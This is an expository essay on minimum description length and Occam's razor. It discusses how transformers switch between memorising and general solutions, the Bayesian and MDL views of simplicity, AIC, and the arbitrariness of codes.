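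Adding urns favours the general method over memorising. It lengthens the table and makes it less useful, because a larger collection of urns more closely resembles the full range of possible urns. Training longer on the same urns favours memorising, because the table stays the same length and saves bits on more sequences. Networks trained on few urns memorised them, while networks trained on many learned the general method. With intermediate numbers of urns, networks first behaved like the general predictor and later like the memorising one, which is the reverse of grokking.

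Wurgaft and colleagues treated the network's behaviour as a weighted average of the two predictors. The log-odds in favour of memorising, after N training steps on D tasks, are

η(N, D) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the general predictor's. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and general predictors in bits. The researchers estimated each length by compressing the predictor's program together with any stored tables. When η is 0, the two predictors get equal weight, and when η is 2, the memorising predictor gets 88%.

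Fitting the formula to the networks' predictions gives values for α, β and γ. The parameter α makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the amount of training, the exponent β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ scales the evidence. If α is 0 and β and γ are both 1, then η is zero when N = ln 2 · (K_M − K_G)/ΔL, which is the crossover formula with the loss in nats.

The fit was very good. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the rest for testing. They did this for 72 combinations of task, network width, sequence length and task size, with 11 training runs in each. The average R² was 0.97 for a version of the task that used straight-line relationships instead of urns. For the urns, the average rank correlation with the networks' predictions was also 0.97. For a third task, classifying items, the average agreement was 0.92.

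The fit doesn't support description length without corrections, though. Without β, the formula penalised complexity much more than the networks did, and without α it predicted that they would memorise much sooner than they did. The bit counts therefore predict the direction of each effect, but its size depends on the fitted corrections. The formula also applies only after an early phase of training, which the researchers identified with a rule of thumb.

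Wurgaft and colleagues' measure of complexity failed in three classification settings. With only a few items to learn, the memorising and general predictors had nearly the same loss and their compressed programs were about the same size, so the formula did not strongly favour memorising, but the networks memorised anyway. Multiplying the size of the general program by five in these settings made the fit good again, although the formula still gave memorising too little weight in some cases. The general method copies the label of a matching item in the sequence, which takes few bits in a programming language but is apparently complex for a transformer. The networks behaved as the lookup-table exception predicts, but the file-compression programs underestimated the complexity of the rule.

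### Which number grows

The statement that more data favour complex solutions is therefore incomplete without saying which number grows.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Effect on the memorising solution | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples of one exact rule | The rule | Longer list, no extra saving | General |
| Different tasks, D | Amount of training | Longer table, smaller saving per sequence | General |
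| Training on the same tasks, N | The D tasks | Same table, larger total saving | Memorising |

In the digit experiments of Marty and colleagues, the watermarks follow the same pattern as the urns, with images in place of training steps.

The formula gives the amount of training at which a network should switch from the general method to memorising. Doubling the number of tasks more than doubles this amount, because α and the shrinking ΔL both delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term alone would quadruple the amount of training. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on up to 512 urns for up to ten million steps and found the faster-than-proportional growth they expected. The last two switches departed from the predicted times, which they attribute to the fading effect of a gradually shrinking learning rate.

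Network width also has a different effect with urns than in modular addition. Wider networks were more likely to memorise the urns, and the fitted β fell as width increased. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so only their relative complexity matters. With urns, memorising always fits better, and only the complexity penalty favours the alternative. If that penalty is weaker for larger networks, they should memorise sooner.

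### Other evidence for the trade-off

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure of complexity. Their networks had to work out a linear relationship from up to 15 example pairs. Networks trained on up to 128 different relationships ended up memorising them, while those trained on 362 or more used the general method, ridge regression. Networks trained on between 16 and 128 relationships first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it.

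Carroll and colleagues measured complexity with the learning coefficient. Memorising networks had a lower coefficient than networks using the general method when there were very few relationships to store, and a higher one when there were more. With very few, memorising was both simpler and more accurate, and the networks went straight to it. The estimates for memorising networks stopped rising above 32 relationships, even though there were more to store. The researchers suspect that the networks had not memorised them completely.

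Their trade-off applies when a network moves from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one, and they say it does not account for grokking. In grokking, the memorising and general solutions both fit the training data, and the network moves to the general one, which is simpler. The number of examples stays fixed, so the delay reflects how long training takes to find the general solution, not a crossover in sample size.

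### When learning speed sets the threshold

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) showed in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that learning speed can also decide which solution a network adopts. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to memorising them, while with more they learned the general method, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself. When they trained 64 networks on 94 chains from different random starting points, some learned the general method early and the others did not learn it within 50,000 steps.

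The researchers then slowed the learning of the part of the network that produces the general method, without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. A two-part code can't explain this shift, because it gives each solution the same description length before and after the change. A prequential code could, because its length depends on the training procedure. In another experiment, the researchers gave the network the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Either code could explain this result, since the added information makes memorising both faster to learn and simpler to describe.

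Gibson and colleagues found evidence of a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, networks first generalised and then memorised, and the time they took to switch rose ever more steeply as the number of chains approached the second threshold. The researchers estimated this threshold by extrapolation, because networks close to it take too long to switch.

An upper limit would settle whether a network always memorises if trained for long enough, which the formulas leave open. According to both Wurgaft's and Carroll's formulas, a network should eventually switch to a memorising solution if that solution has even slightly lower loss. Carroll and colleagues saw no such switch with 362 or more relationships and could not say whether longer training would have produced one. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with hundreds of tasks were still drifting slowly towards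 memorising when training ended. Gibson and colleagues attribute their limit to the network's capacity to store and read out the chains. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that reads out the chains lowered the limit about tenfold.

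## A strategy or a belief: what justifies simplicity when data are few

Under MDL, the number of measurements a researcher takes of a robot arm affects how complex a model of the arm they should accept. The arm's geometry is the same however many measurements they take, so it is not obvious why a small sample should favour a simple model. The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, whom Grünwald quotes, asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?"

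### Simplicity as a strategy

Grünwald replies that MDL does not assume that simple models are more likely to be true. Choosing simple models for small samples is a strategy, and a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

In his example, the output is exp(x) plus noise, with x between −1 and 1, and the candidate models are polynomials. No polynomial equals exp(x), but one of high enough degree comes arbitrarily close, and the degree that MDL selects rises with n. Suppose that the inputs cover the range evenly and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the half-log formula, MDL switches from the second-degree polynomial to the third-degree one at about 60 examples, to the fourth-degree one at about 8,000, and to the fifth-degree one at about 1.3 million.

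The process is exp(x) at every sample size. A researcher with ten examples can pick the second-degree polynomial without claiming that the process is a parabola. Adding a cubic term would reduce the average squared error by 0.0007 if its coefficient were known exactly, but estimating the coefficient from ten examples adds about 0.001. The cubic polynomial starts to predict better at about 14 examples, and MDL switches to it later than that, as it also switched late with the text of *Dorian Gray*.

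Grünwald's reason for the strategy is that a rich class of models can fit almost any small data set, so we learn little from a good fit. Ten examples with two possible labels each can be labeled in 1,024 ways. If a class contains about a million rules (2^20) that each label these inputs at random, about a thousand of them will match any given labeling, even one produced by coin tosses. With only eight such rules, the chance that any matches a coin-tossed labeling is below 1%, so a perfect fit is much better evidence. With 100 examples there are about 10^30 labelings, and even a class of a million rules is very unlikely to contain one that fits by luck.

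The same thing happens with real models. Stevens' law and Fechner's law both describe how perceived brightness depends on light intensity, and both have two adjustable parameters. Grünwald describes a study in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the samples because it can take more shapes and so follows the noise more closely.

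In his earlier article, Grünwald adds that an overly simple model can still be useful, while a far too complex one is typically worthless. A model that is too simple makes about the same average error on new data as on the sample, so the researcher has a fair idea of how good it is. A model that is much too complex can fit the sample perfectly and still predict badly. The oversized networks that did well on 50 photographs of faces are an exception, probably because training doesn't choose at random among all the weight settings that fit.

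The counting argument shows that the training error is reliable, but not that it is low. If all eight rules are poor, the researcher gets an accurate estimate of a high error. Grünwald acknowledges that no method can work well if the class contains no good model. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems show that every learning method is biased towards some kinds of problem. Grünwald argues that this doesn't make all methods equally good, because a researcher always works with some class of models and can match the method's bias to it. But the researcher still needs some reason to think that the class contains a useful model.

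### Neal's case for large networks at any sample size

Radford Neal takes nearly the opposite view. In his 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, he argues that Bayesian methods let researchers use complex networks without fear of overfitting, even when training data are limited. He accepts that complex models overfit if the researcher picks the single best-fitting setting of the weights. He instead proposes Bayesian averaging over all settings, which Cheng and Spiegel approximated in their study of double descent. With averaging, he writes in the book, "concern about overfitting is not a good reason to limit complexity" (quoted in Ma, 2017).

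Neal (2004) says in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning* that the model and the prior should express what the researcher knows about the problem. The amount of data is not part of that knowledge, so it should not affect the choice. He thinks a network with only a few hidden nodes is rarely a reasonable model, because the true function is seldom a sum of a few S-shaped curves. He prefers a network with many hidden nodes, which can approximate any function, whether there are ten examples or ten thousand.

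The prior has to keep the output of such a network from growing with the number of hidden nodes, N. The output is a bias plus the sum of the hidden nodes' contributions, so if the outgoing weights kept the same typical size, it would grow like √N. Neal therefore makes the standard deviation of these weights shrink like 1/√N, which keeps the spread of the output the same. As N increases, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, in which the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. He illustrates this with a function from a network of 10,000 hidden nodes. If the nodes are smooth and S-shaped, the functions are smooth however many nodes the network has.

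Alice and Bob can use the Bayesian average as a code. As N grows, the distribution over functions approaches a limit, so the code length does too. Beyond some width, extra nodes add almost nothing to the code length, whether there are 10 examples or 10 million. Sample size limits the number of nodes only under codes that add a certain number of bits for every node or weight, like the robot-arm code and the half-log formula.

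Neal's networks still favor simple functions, but through a prior that does not depend on the number of training examples. With few examples, the averaged prediction is smooth and uncertain. It becomes more detailed as examples accumulate, while the network stays the same size.

### What each view predicts for a few coin tosses

The predictions differ in the earlier coin-toss example. MDL chooses between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. A researcher who thinks every bias is equally likely uses Laplace's rule from the start, as Neal would advise. A researcher who gives the two models equal prior probability averages their predictions, weighting each model by how well it has predicted so far.

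| Tosses seen | MDL's choice | MDL's probability that the next toss is 1 | Laplace's rule | Average of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, with one 1 | Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10, with two 1s | Unknown bias | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 100, with twenty 1s | Unknown bias | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After three tosses, the probabilities range from 0.40 to 0.50. After 100, they are the same to two decimal places. MDL's prediction also changes abruptly when MDL switches models, while the average changes gradually.

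If the aim is only to predict, the two sides have little to disagree about, because both allow a researcher to average models instead of choosing one. An average of models is itself a code, and Grünwald includes such averages among the codes that MDL allows. For the tosses 0, 0, 1, an equal-weight average of the fair coin and Laplace's rule takes 3.26 bits, more than the fair coin alone but less than Laplace's rule alone. At any sample size, such an average of two models takes at most one bit more than the better of the two.

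Sometimes a researcher does need a single model. Grünwald gives the example of a biologist reconstructing an evolutionary tree. The probabilities may be spread over several quite different trees, and a mixture of them is almost impossible to interpret. If the biologist must pick one, the amount of data again affects how detailed it should be.

The two sides also disagree about what the prior means. Neal treats its probabilities as degrees of belief. Grünwald objects that people often use models they know to be wrong. Engineers have modelled speech with simple random processes that nobody thinks produce speech, and it is strange to have degrees of belief about which of several false models is true. In MDL the same numbers are only used to get a short code. Neal acknowledges that no model and prior express a researcher's knowledge perfectly. He recommends reducing the flaws until they are unlikely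 to matter, and says that if this isn't possible, "it may be better to use some other approach".

### Forster and Sober on simplicity and fit

In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used AIC to explain why simplicity matters less as data accumulate. They asked how accurately a family of curves will predict new data once the researcher has fitted it to the old data. Akaike's theorem estimates this accuracy per data point as

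(1/n) × (log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The log-likelihood grows in proportion to n, but k stays the same, so simplicity has less and less influence on the score.

Suppose data points lie close to a straight line but bend slightly, and a parabola lowers the average squared error by 4% of the noise variance. With 20 points, this improves the log-likelihood by 0.4 nats, less than the one nat AIC subtracts for the extra parameter, so AIC selects the line. With 200 points, the improvement is 4 nats, so AIC selects the parabola. The improvement equals the penalty at 50 points under AIC and at about 120 under the half-log formula. Noise may well produce a slight bend in 20 points but is unlikely to produce the same bend in 200.

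The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old, along with some technical conditions, but it does not require the true curve to be simple. Forster and Sober's justification is therefore similar to Grünwald's, except that the goal is accurate prediction instead of short descriptions.

Forster and Sober also used AIC to criticise Bayesian philosophy of science. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy replied in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* that the right measure of simplicity is Wallace's message length. They argue that message length works well on many statistical problems where AIC is inadequate, and that it is always defined, whereas AIC sometimes isn't. Wallace chose codes that give the shortest message on average under a subjective prior, while Rissanen preferred codes that do well in the worst case. Grünwald notes that the two methods often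 give similar results in practice, although only Wallace's rests on belief.

### When the choice of code decides

The oldest objection to MDL is that description length is arbitrary because it depends on the code. Grünwald discusses a partial answer, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given data set differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on the data.

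Suppose that two languages both describe a straight line in 40 bits. Describing a sine curve takes 100 bits in language A, which has no sine function, and 35 bits in language B, which has one built in. Each output takes 6 bits given the line and 5.5 bits given the sine curve. The table shows the total description lengths, with the shorter total for each language in bold.

| Examples (n) | Language A: line | Language A: sine curve | Language B: line | Language B: sine curve |
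|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **100** | 155 | 100 | **90** |
| 50 | **340** | 375 | 340 | **310** |
| 1,000 | 6,040 | **5,600** | 6,040 | **5,535** |

The two languages select different models below 120 examples, and both select the sine curve above that. Their code lengths for the sine curve always differ by 65 bits, which is 42% of the total in language A at 10 examples but about 1% at 1,000. The choice of code therefore matters most when data are few, which is also when a researcher relies most on MDL. The invariance theorem doesn't rule out a large effect, because it puts no limit on how large the constant can be.

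More data don't always remove the disagreement. If two models fit equally well, the choice between them depends on the code at every sample size. This could matter for the digit networks, where two cues may be equally reliable in the training images but not elsewhere.

Bayesian priors have the same effect, as an example from Neal shows. His model uses a straight line to separate seven points perfectly into two classes. He drew 10,000 random lines passing within 3 units of the origin, and 450 of them classified all seven points correctly. The model therefore gives the labels a probability of about 0.045, so they take 4.5 bits instead of 7. Neal points out that allowing lines up to 10 units away would lower this probability. If none of the more distant lines fits, it falls to 0.0135 and the labels take 6.2 bits. The wider prior adds the same 1.7 bits however many points there are, but with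 seven points that is more than two thirds of the 2.5 bits saved.

Neal nevertheless denies that priors are arbitrary, because researchers can check them against their beliefs. He meant his first prior for the lines to treat all positions equally, but when he drew sample lines from it, he saw an unintended gap around the origin, so he changed the prior. This check is harder for a network because, as he says, the prior over functions is what matters, and the researcher has to work it out from the prior over weights.

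Grünwald replies that MDL doesn't allow just any code. In its refined version, normalised maximum likelihood determines a model's complexity, which depends only on the distributions the model contains. Describing a coin by its odds instead of its probability of heads therefore doesn't change the complexity. For finite lists of well-behaved models, this leaves nothing arbitrary. Most neural networks are outside this group because the normalising sum is infinite or nobody can compute it, so researchers who measure these networks' description lengths use codes that involve choices.

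Grünwald accepts that some arbitrariness remains when researchers have to divide a large set of distributions into simple and complex ones. His example is Markov chains with two parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. The usual simpler model sets the two equal, which makes each outcome independent of the last. But a researcher could instead assume that the previous outcome is equally likely to repeat whether it was a 0 or a 1, and this model also has one parameter.

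The choice of division matters for short sequences such as 0101010101. With Laplace's rule, encoding this sequence takes 11.4 bits under the independent model, 5.9 under the two-parameter chain and 4.3 under the one-parameter repetition model. A researcher who starts from the usual division selects the two-parameter chain, while one who starts from the other division selects the repetition model. Grünwald says that every method that selects both a model and its parameters faces this problem, and that the only alternative, treating all hypotheses alike, leads to extreme overfitting.

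### Does learning theory justify Occam's razor?

Learning theory proves that when a class of rules is small compared with the sample, a rule's error on the training examples is unlikely to be far from its error on new ones. This seems to justify simplicity without depending on beliefs, but Neal argues that people misread the result. The result is about how often the two errors differ across all samples, while researchers want to know the probability that they differ given the training error they have seen. He says that no valid statement about this probability is possible without a prior over the situations that might arise.

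Suppose a researcher faces 1,000 problems, each with ten examples, and uses the same eight rules for all of them. In 999 problems, the labels are coin tosses that no rule can predict. In the remaining problem, one of the rules is always right. A rule will fit all ten examples by luck in about eight of the 999 problems. The guarantee still holds, because misleading fits occur in less than 1% of problems, but only about one in nine perfect fits is genuine. With 100 examples per problem, lucky fits almost never occur. The researcher's beliefs about which problems are likely therefore matter most when samples are small, as does the choice of code.

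Sober later defended parsimony by arguing that methods such as AIC behave well as the sample grows without limit. Belot's *Sober as a Judge* (2016) raises worries about this form of argument. One difficulty is that a result about very large samples does not establish what to do with 100 examples, where simplicity has the most influence.

The counting argument also doesn't determine which rules should be on the short list. Eight long, bizarre rules get the same guarantee as eight simple ones, as long as the researcher chooses them before seeing the labels. Learning theory therefore supports considering only a few rules when data are few, but the reason for choosing simple ones has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the problem.

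The requirement to fix the list in advance is easy to break. A researcher can fit a curve through every data point, then define a family that contains only that curve. The family has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly, so AIC ranks it above every other family. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity leads to good inferences only when there is a positive reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model.

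MDL excludes such families by requiring Alice and Bob to agree on a code before she sees the outputs. A researcher can legitimately compute description lengths with several codes, for example at 8, 16 and 32 bits per weight, and report the shortest total if the message also states which code it uses. Choosing among 16 codes agreed on in advance adds only 4 bits. If the researcher invents a new code after seeing the labels, Bob can't decode the message unless Alice also sends him a description of the code. With 100 two-class examples, that description could easily take more bits than the labels.
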